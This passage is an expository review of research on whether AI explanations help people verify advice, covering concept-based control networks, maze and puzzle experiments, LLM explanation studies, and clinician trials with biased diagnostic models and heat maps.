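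| Concept | Present? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lead pursuit | Yes | 0.3 |
| Climb | Yes | 0.2 |
| Lag pursuit | No | 0.3 |
| Dive | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.8** |

The command is exactly right and the contributions add up, so the network satisfies independence. But it fails sufficiency, because the two concepts that are present supply only 0.5. The penalty is the square of the shortfall, 0.3² = 0.09. An instructor who read "lead pursuit, climb" would get a correct description of the flight but a poor explanation of the command, since more than a third of the command came from a concept that was supposed to be absent.

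To apply the necessity rule, a second model generates the vector an absent concept would have had if it were present, and training penalises any change this causes in the output. But the sufficiency rule requires "dive" to affect the output whenever the aircraft really is diving. The two rules seem to conflict, and training can only strike a balance between them.

Rountree and colleagues scored the finished networks with a separate method. They took similar test cases that differed in one label, such as climbing and diving, swapped the concepts' internal values between them one group at a time, and recorded how much the output changed. The score is the share of this change that came from concepts present in the scene. They applied this method to the aircraft task and to CarRacing, a simple driving game whose concepts are left, right and straight.

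| | Aircraft | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts present at once | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Share expected if all concepts mattered equally | 50% | 33% |
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| CCW-Net without the extra rules | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% |

CW-Net's shares are what one would expect if the effect were spread randomly over the concepts. Yet it identified the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time in both tasks. A person checking its explanations against the scene would have found them nearly always right but learned little about what was moving the controls.

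Rountree and colleagues' result suggests that the problem in the second invented table above, where a concept close to zero determines the choice, may be common. It doesn't refute the claim that CW-Net's choice passes entirely through its concepts. They also did not run this test on Motional's car, where the planner chooses among trajectories and the list of concepts is different.

One objection is that the absence of a concept can be a good reason for an action. A driver speeds up partly because there is no cyclist, and a planner that did the same would score lower on this test. The objection is weaker in the driving game, where knowing that the road bends left is enough to know that it doesn't bend right. On a real road, it might be better to list important absences on the display than to train the planner to disregard them.

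Most of CCW-Net's improvement came from its design, in which absent concepts contribute nothing. The extra rules added about six percentage points on the aircraft task and two on CarRacing, and the margins of error overlap in both. A test on bird photographs also supports this. Without the extra rules, CCW-Net attributed 91.3% of the effect to features the bird had, compared with 41.6% for an older kind of network that also predicts concepts first and bases its answers on them.

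The new design can reduce accuracy. On CarRacing, CCW-Net's error in copying the expert's steering, throttle and braking was 0.0419, about 28 times CW-Net's 0.0015. The researchers watched both complete the task. That is reassuring for a game but would not be enough for a real car. On the aircraft task, the errors were almost the same. CCW-Net also did worse in bends, where about a quarter of the effect came from the concept "straight".

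It is also sensitive to bad labels. When the researchers made 10% of the training labels wrong, the share of the effect from concepts that were present fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in one set of aircraft runs, while the accuracy of the concepts barely changed. Leaving 90% of the data unlabelled did far less harm. This suggests that a company labelling millions of driving scenes may benefit more from a small, carefully checked set than from a large, carelessly labelled one.

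On the aircraft task, CCW-Net represented each concept as a vector of 16 numbers. The extra rules improved the score with these vectors but made almost no difference with a single number per concept. This makes a display harder to design. A dashboard could show "Climb 98%" from the vector's length, but the vector's direction also helps determine how the aircraft climbs, and the 16 numbers that define it have no names.

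## Puzzles and advice: when an explanation makes an answer checkable

A driver has a second or two to judge a car's braking, but someone who takes a machine's advice on a puzzle or a loan application can usually stop and check it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps such a person only as far as it lets them verify the advice. Their argument goes roughly like this:

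1. The point of having a person and a machine decide together is to do better than either would alone.
2. To manage that, the person has to accept the machine's good advice and catch its bad advice.
3. A person who can't check the advice can only trust it blindly or ignore it, and neither policy beats working alone or leaving everything to the machine.
4. So an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer.
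5. Most explanations describe how the machine reached its answer, for instance which inputs carried the most weight. That doesn't show whether the answer is right.
6. Most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

They conclude that explanations will rarely make the pair better than either member alone. The claim covers only individual decisions, and they accept that explanations can help engineers debug a model or regulators audit it.

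On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. Suppose a program guesses the exit of a maze and then draws a route to it. The route is unfaithful, because it played no part in the guess, but anyone who traces it can see that the exit is right.

Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. If a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is negative.

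Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 experiments. In five of them, the explanations let people verify the system's advice, and the person and system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow verification, and none of them shows that explanations made the pair better than both members. The pair did beat both in three of these 24, but it also did so when the person saw only the advice and a confidence score.

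The split looks cleaner than the evidence justifies. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allow verification, and at least one of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is doubtful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote, had listed that experiment among the studies where the machine would have done better alone.

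Verification is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. There are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) ways to colour a map of 50 countries with three colours, and finding one in which no neighbours match may take a long search. Checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once. Mazes have the same property on a smaller scale, although finding that a proposed route crosses a wall rules out only that route, and another may still work.

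### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Whether reliance counts as appropriate usually depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard, because nobody can apply it until the result is known. Suppose a program gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By this standard, a bank clerk who follows the advice both times has relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, without doing anything differently.

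They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting advice when the machine is more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knows at the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a machine that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the machine is wrong.

Outcome grading can also miss large differences in results. In one of their examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with a program that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both see immediately whether it is right, and when it is wrong they sort the image themselves. If the program is right with probability *a* and the person alone with probability *h*, the pair is right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded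 reliance, but Blake is wrong far more often.

Strategy grading is based only on who is more likely to be right, so it needs a correction before it can apply to driving. Phantom braking shows that a good strategy must also account for the harm of each mistake.

### A maze with four exits

The experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) fit Fok and Weld's argument best. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had no obvious reason to trust either the AI or themselves more.

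Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either drawn on the maze or written beside it as a list ("left, up, right, up..."). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Participants practised with feedback and then did 30 mazes without it, six of them with wrong suggestions, or half as many if the mazes were hard. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

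| What changed | Maze | Drop in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn route added to the suggestion | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawn route added to the suggestion | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Drawn route added to the suggestion | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn route instead of a written one | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn route instead of a written one | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
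| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These numbers are almost certainly differences in log-odds rather than percentage points. If so, the drawn route cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze by a factor of about 5.7 (*e*^1.74). People who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them with the route. In a later experiment with 114 people, the drawn route had a larger effect on hard mazes (2.47).

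The written route contained the same information as the drawn one but helped no more than the suggestion alone. To check it, participants had to follow dozens of words while keeping their place in the maze, which may be as much work as solving it. So an explanation that contains the proof isn't enough unless people can check it with little effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard and make no difference when it is easy. The claim about hard tasks is well supported, but the study doesn't establish that the route was useless in easy mazes, because the interval for those mazes is wide enough to include the effect found for hard ones. The estimated effect does rise with difficulty, as the theory predicts.

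They had also tried the idea on a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs. The effects looked small, so they stopped early and didn't report the values. They think the task was too easy because even five paragraphs could be skimmed. That may be right, but it is a little less convincing because they decided it after seeing that the explanations didn't help.

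In another version of the hard maze, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong exit. They probably made only about 45 decisions in total, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be several per cent. More importantly, real systems can seldom offer such a display, because a program that can detect that its route crosses a wall can reject the route and search again. People need help with the errors that the program doesn't detect.

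### How cheap a check has to be

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by saying that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against its benefits. On their account, people who overrely may have decided, perhaps without much thought, that checking isn't worth it, so they aren't necessarily gullible or lazy.

A simple model shows when it is worth it. Let *a* be the chance that the machine is right, *h* the chance that the person can solve the problem alone, *V* the value of a right answer, *S* the effort of solving the problem and *C* the effort of checking the machine's answer. Assume that a check always reveals whether the answer is wrong, and that the person then solves the problem. Checking only pays off when the machine is wrong, and it is then worth whatever solving the problem is worth. So checking beats blind acceptance if

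*C* < (1 − *a*)(*hV* − *S*)

Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time, the person can solve 80% of the mazes, a right answer earns 50 cents, and solving a maze takes effort that the person values at 20 cents. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2 × (40 − 20) = 4 cents of effort. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, no check is worthwhile, which fits the effect of the bonus. (These values are invented, apart from the machine's accuracy and the bonuses.)

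The model also implies that as a system becomes more accurate, its explanations must become easier to check, or sensible people will stop checking them. If the machine is right 99% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.2 cents. Higher stakes justify more effort in checking, and the stakes are much higher on a road than in a maze.

To measure how much people valued an explanation, the researchers offered 76 participants a choice between doing a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the route as well for fewer. They adjusted the lower amount until it settled. Participants gave up more credits for explanations that made checking easier. A drawn route was worth about 17 more credits to them in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more than a written route.

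### Persuasive explanations of reviews and exam questions

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues show what happens when an explanation doesn't make checking easier. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions, but the programs in those studies were more accurate than the people, who would also have improved by accepting every answer the program gave. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the program and people were about equally accurate, at around 85% for reviews and 66% for the LSAT.

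Everyone who had the program's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation: highlighted words or phrases for reviews, and a short written argument for the LSAT. One of the researchers prepared the LSAT arguments, including one supporting each wrong choice.

People judging beer reviews were 89% accurate when they saw the program's recommendation and confidence score, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the program alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were 88% accurate. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

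This lack of an overall effect on beer reviews and the LSAT came from two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to agree with the program whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the program was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the program got wrong, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

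Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that their theory can account for these results because a review is so easy to judge that highlighting saves little effort, and assessing an LSAT argument takes about as much effort as answering the question. Participants' comments fit this account. Of the explanation users whose comments the researchers coded, only about 5% mentioned using the explanations to check the program's reasoning. More said they used them to read faster.

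Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers when the program's confidence was low. People then agreed with the doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. On reviews, which have only two possible answers, this suggests they rejected good advice along with bad.

### Can an explanation help without verifying the answer?

Perhaps the most important objection to Fok and Weld is that people learn from explanations. An explanation that can't settle today's decision may still help a person learn where the system tends to fail, as Motional's safety driver learned from the dashboard to be careful around cyclists. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may do this over time, but reply that their claim concerns a single decision. That is consistent, but it leaves out much of what matters to a driver who will use the same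 car for years.

It also exposes a gap in the third step of their argument. Someone who can't verify individual answers can still trust the machine on some kinds of case and not on others. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time on half of its cases and 65% of the time on the rest, while a person is right 75% of the time on both. The program alone scores 80%. A person who follows it on the first half and works alone on the second scores 85%, better than either alone, without verifying any answers. Fok and Weld themselves give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Their remaining claim is that explaining a particular answer rarely adds much to knowing which kinds of case the machine handles well.

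Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether a system can simply tell people its strengths and weaknesses. They asked 272 people to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the advice, and others also saw the program's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy on similar people. To estimate the last of these, the researchers trained a second model to predict the program's errors.

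All three kinds of information about the program's performance improved people's decisions. Confidence scores and accuracy on similar people also helped participants tell when to trust the advice, with accuracy on similar people helping slightly more. We shouldn't make much of that difference, because the researchers had chosen cases where the two numbers were both above 80% or both below it. The second model was also right only 66% of the time on a test where guessing would score about 50%. In half of the cases where the advice was wrong, the numbers were misleadingly high, a weakness they share with displays of uncertainty in cars.

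A second objection is that an explanation can prompt people to use their own knowledge. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor can see that something has gone wrong. Fok and Weld accept that such flaws can reveal errors but doubt that they often do. Programs frequently make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and they sometimes give the right answer for a bad reason, which may lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. A doctor who catches a real mistake still has to make the diagnosis. Experiments with clinicians have tested the overall effect of these possibilities.

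Explanations can also show people where to look. If a program draws only 90% of a route through a maze, the person still has to find the rest, but this is much easier than starting from nothing. Fok and Weld count this as partial verification because it reduces the effort of checking. This is sensible, but it makes their theory harder to refute, since they could say that any explanation that helps must have made checking easier. A fair test would measure how long people take to solve the problem alone and how long they take to check an answer with the explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will help.

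### Explanations from language models

Language models explain nearly all their answers, usually fluently, so they are good for testing whether people use explanations to check answers or just find them reassuring. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional assistant, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

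| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's experiments. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as an aid to checking should. People were most accurate overall with sources alone, although they rated answers with both sources and explanations as better justified.

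But the sources helped less than they could have, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the answer was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused all of this difference. Most of the people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one case, the assistant answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can refute this answer by dividing the two numbers, which gives roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations didn't. The contradictions helped, but people still agreed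 with most of these answers, only slightly less often than when there was no explanation (about 73%). The questions themselves may account for some of the difference, because Kim and colleagues found contradictions in the explanations for just three questions and didn't assign them at random.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, covers the opposite situation, where people can't check the answer. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, judged a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

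| What came with the answer | Accepted when it was right | Accepted when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, people who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. This doesn't match the abstract's claim that the traces made people accept answers regardless of whether they were right. That claim fits the one-sided argument better. Participants rated that argument the most helpful explanation for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

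People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer. This is promising because people who can't solve a problem may still be able to compare two arguments about it. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. The apparent advantage of the traces could easily be chance too, so it doesn't show that explanations can help people who can't verify the answer.

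When people can check the individual steps, the layout of the reasoning may matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in a model's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and asked 50 people to find them in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly saw errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that stated a plan before carrying it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

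People preferred the plan by only 13 votes to 11. The false-alarm rates are also based on very few judgements, probably about five mistakes against two. The difference in finding errors is much larger and probably real, at least for these problems. A plan adds text that people have to read and match to the steps, much as the written route in the maze added work without adding information.

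## Clinicians checking diagnoses with and without explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration wants developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how well this works in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023.

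The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one.

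Clinicians did two vignettes without help and six with a model's estimate for each disease. For three of the six, the estimates came from an ordinary model. For the other three, the model was biased about one disease, as the trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes. Depending on the clinician's group, it always gave a high likelihood of:

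- pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older
- heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or higher
- COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray

About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the regions of the X-ray that contributed most to the model's estimate. Without help, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
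|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary model and heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased model. This difference was not significant, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may therefore help somewhat, but probably not enough to make up the loss.

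Accuracy on the affected disease may also have fallen by more than the reported figures show, because each biased model was biased about only one of the three diseases. If the figures average the judgements on all three, and accuracy on the other two did not change, accuracy on the affected disease fell by about 34 points.

Whether such a model does more good than harm depends on the share of patients its bias affects, *b*. With heat maps, the model improves overall accuracy if 4.4(1 − *b*) > 9.1*b*, or *b* is below about 33%. Without them, the limit is about 20%. These limits are rough, but for the model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80, *b* could easily exceed both in a ward for elderly patients.

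Wrong advice remains a problem with newer systems. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, showed physicians an AI's suggestions during the consultation. The suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. Physicians who could not see the suggestions made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 such cases (40%), probably because the same cases mislead both. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), so much of the agreement may not have been due to overreliance on the advice.

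### Why the heat maps did not protect clinicians

The University of Michigan's account includes an X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The researchers had trained the model to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, and bone density gives a clue to a patient's age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

A heat map shows where the model found something but doesn't identify it, so to catch the mistake, a clinician had to see that the bright areas were bones, work out that the model was using them to estimate age, and realise that its pneumonia prediction was based mainly on age. Jabbour says that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

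Even a clinician who worked all this out would have learned only that the model's diagnosis was based on a bad reason. The patient might still have pneumonia, as many people over 80 with respiratory failure do. So the heat map did not make the diagnosis verifiable in Fok and Weld's sense.

The bias towards filtered X-rays was probably even harder to see. A filter changes the whole image, so there may be no particular region for a heat map to highlight.

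Heat maps could be more useful to someone auditing the model than to a clinician. An auditor who saw bones highlighted in every one of a hundred heat maps would soon become suspicious, but each clinician in the trial saw only three biased cases.

Explanations also seem to add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The last gain was not significant, and it could have come from practice because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

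### What would justify rejecting the diagnosis?

Suppose the patient in that X-ray is 84 and has swollen legs, no fever and a normal white-cell count. (These details and the numbers below are invented.) The model outputs a high likelihood of pneumonia. The clinician could have three kinds of reasons for rejecting that diagnosis.

Before seeing the model's estimate, the clinician puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the absence of fever and the normal white-cell count are each half as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, each finding halves the odds, which fall to 0.5 to 3, or about 14%. The real drop would be smaller because the two findings often occur together. An explanation that listed these findings would let the clinician check each one against the patient's record. The vignettes already contained this kind of evidence, but the heat map drew attention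 to the bones instead.

Swollen legs suggest heart failure, a rival diagnosis that could also explain the breathing trouble. This gives the clinician something else to treat and makes pneumonia less necessary as an explanation. But it can't rule pneumonia out, because the patient may have both. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested formats with 101 radiologists, including a list of the five most likely diagnoses. Such a list gives clinicians rival diagnoses but no evidence for choosing between them.

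The model could come with a warning that it reports pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. For a patient in that group, the clinician would know that the model would have reported pneumonia whether or not the patient had it, so the estimate should stay at 40%. This is the easiest check because it requires only the patient's age. It doesn't settle the diagnosis, but it returns the clinician to working alone, and in Jabbour's trial clinicians did about 11 points better alone than with the biased model. However, somebody has to discover the weakness before clinicians can be warned about it.

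### Sleep specialists with more time and more explanation

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, gave much more detailed explanations to eight professionals with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. The professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, on overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing, pulse and other signals. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

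With opaque assistance, the AI only highlighted where it had detected an arousal. With transparent assistance, specialists could also see its confidence at each moment, the confidence it needed to report an arousal, and which signals had influenced it most. They used each kind of assistance either from the start or to revise markings they had first made alone.

The table compares their markings with those of the clinical experts whose work had trained the AI. An F1 score of 1 means perfect agreement.

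| Assistance | Specialist with AI (F1) | AI alone (F1) | Specialist's score ÷ AI's score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |
| Transparent, from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |
| Opaque, for revision | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| Transparent, for revision | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |

Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance by about 30% when specialists revised their work. That figure is the relative difference between the ratios in the fourth column (0.90 and 0.69). The specialists' own scores rose by only about 13%, and the rest of the gain comes from dividing by a lower score for the AI. The ratio is also a strange measure of good judgement, because anyone who accepted all the AI's markings would get a perfect 1.

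A more serious problem is that each row comes from a different patient's recording, and all eight specialists had the same recording for a given row. The gain could therefore come from differences between the recordings rather than from the explanations. When specialists had help from the start, their scores were slightly lower with transparent assistance than with opaque assistance.

The benefit of any assistance also depended on who decided what counted as an arousal. When specialists revised their work, their average score against the AI's training standard rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Against a consensus built mainly from the specialists' own unaided markings, it was 0.57 before and after. They found more of the consensus arousals (64 on average, up from 51) but also marked many more that were not in the consensus (about 90, up from 56). This comparison slightly disadvantages the AI, since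 a real arousal that nearly everyone had missed would count as a mistake. Still, it seems that the AI mostly moved specialists towards the standard it was trained on, and that they could not reliably tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

The explanations should have given them some reason for doubt. Clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves, but the AI's summary chart ranked breathing movements and pulse highest. One specialist said that the AI's data "differs greatly from the data that an evaluator normally pays attention to". Unlike the bones on the X-ray, though, breathing and pulse can be useful clues to an arousal. The researchers also warn that their method may have distorted the importance of some signals, so the chart may not accurately show what the AI relied on.

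Specialists nevertheless rated their trust in the transparent AI at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the opaque one and 8.4 for confidence in their own manual marking. They also thought the transparent AI's suggestions were easier to check, although checking took about twice as long, partly because the study required them to engage with the explanations.

### The specialist who trusted the AI most

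One participant, HU-5, said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the recordings that specialists revised, only 35% of the AI's markings were correct when judged against the consensus, and 62% when judged against the standard used to train it. When revising with the AI's help, HU-5 found 19 more of the consensus arousals but also added 80 false ones. HU-5's overall score stayed at 0.39, the lowest in the group.

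Kraft and colleagues conclude that this trust was misplaced. They are probably right, although HU-5 had also marked far too many arousals when working alone, so the AI may have reinforced an existing habit rather than created one. In another session, HU-5 looked only at the places the AI had highlighted, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. HU-5's arousal count was closer to the training standard than any other specialist's in that condition. Trusting the AI worked well there because it happened to be accurate on that recording, but HU-5 could not have caught an arousal that the AI missed.

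### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the problem with decision aids is that they start with a recommendation. People tend to fixate on the recommended answer, and the explanation usually defends it. Miller compares such a system to a friend called Bluster, who always gives an opinion and then justifies it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision aids to work like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven decision support.

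His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions, which works as follows:

1. The program starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, without choosing between them.
2. The doctor selects one to examine, for example basal cell carcinoma.
3. The program lists evidence for it (the lesion's location and colour, scarring, occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching, a recent change of colour).
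4. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way and then decides.

Miller supports the idea with research on how experts think. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A program that lists evidence against the doctor's favoured diagnosis would make this easier.

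For the 84-year-old patient, such a program might still count age as strong evidence for pneumonia, because a biased model would produce biased evidence. But the clinician would see age next to the normal white-cell count and could decide how much each should matter. The approach helps less if the program wrongly drops a disease from the shortlist, since the clinician may never consider it.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes effort. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions when people have time to explore the options, so it does not suit a driver whose car has just braked.

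### Has anyone tested it?

An early controlled comparison, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), found that people who used the hypothesis-driven approach were less likely to reject good advice than people who saw only an AI's explanation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran a more detailed test with 290 members of the UK public. Participants judged whether a particular theme linked some of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group worked alone, three groups got a recommendation in some form, and a fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation.

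Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People without a recommendation were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. What changed was how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. The researchers measured this with

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of real themes that people accepted, *F* is the share of false themes that they accepted, and *Z* converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means that people needed less evidence.

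| Help | Change in *c*, compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration of alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The baseline was 1.16. If we assume that people's ability to tell real themes from false ones (*Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)) is 1, adding a recommendation with an explanation raises the share of real themes they accept from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from about 5% to 9%.

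Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but it isn't clearly harmful. People working alone were very cautious, and recommendations moved them closer to zero, where they would be equally ready to accept and reject. For a dangerous but treatable disease, a doctor may be right to act on less evidence. The study also doesn't show that withholding the recommendation prevents the shift. The change was −0.09 when the recommendation was withheld, which is not far from the −0.19 for a recommendation without an explanation, and the paper reports no direct comparison of the two.

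Word puzzles also differ greatly from medicine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns medical emergencies, notes that researchers know little about how well this kind of support works for experts doing real tasks. Doctors may not want it. When Miller asked an audience, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, but six of the eight sleep specialists preferred to see the AI's suggestions from the start.

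*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, in which about 100 clinicians will each review eight vignettes of patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The AI's output will be deliberately misleading in half of the vignettes. Clinicians will first estimate how likely each diagnosis is. In some experimental conditions, the system will then use the AI's output to update the clinician's estimate instead of showing a separate probability.

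Suppose the AI's output multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by four. A clinician who started at 20% would move to 50%, while one who had good evidence against the diagnosis and started at 2% would move to about 8%. If the AI is wrong, the second clinician has a much smaller error to correct.

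## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Researchers judge explanations in about six ways, which differ in how well they measure people's ability to assess a response. The weakest compares an explanation's text with one written by a person. The strongest counts the right responses that people accept and the wrong ones that they reject. If Kraft and colleagues had asked sleep specialists only how much they trusted the transparent AI, its explanations would have looked successful, even though they did not clearly improve the specialists' judgement.

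### Similarity to a reference text

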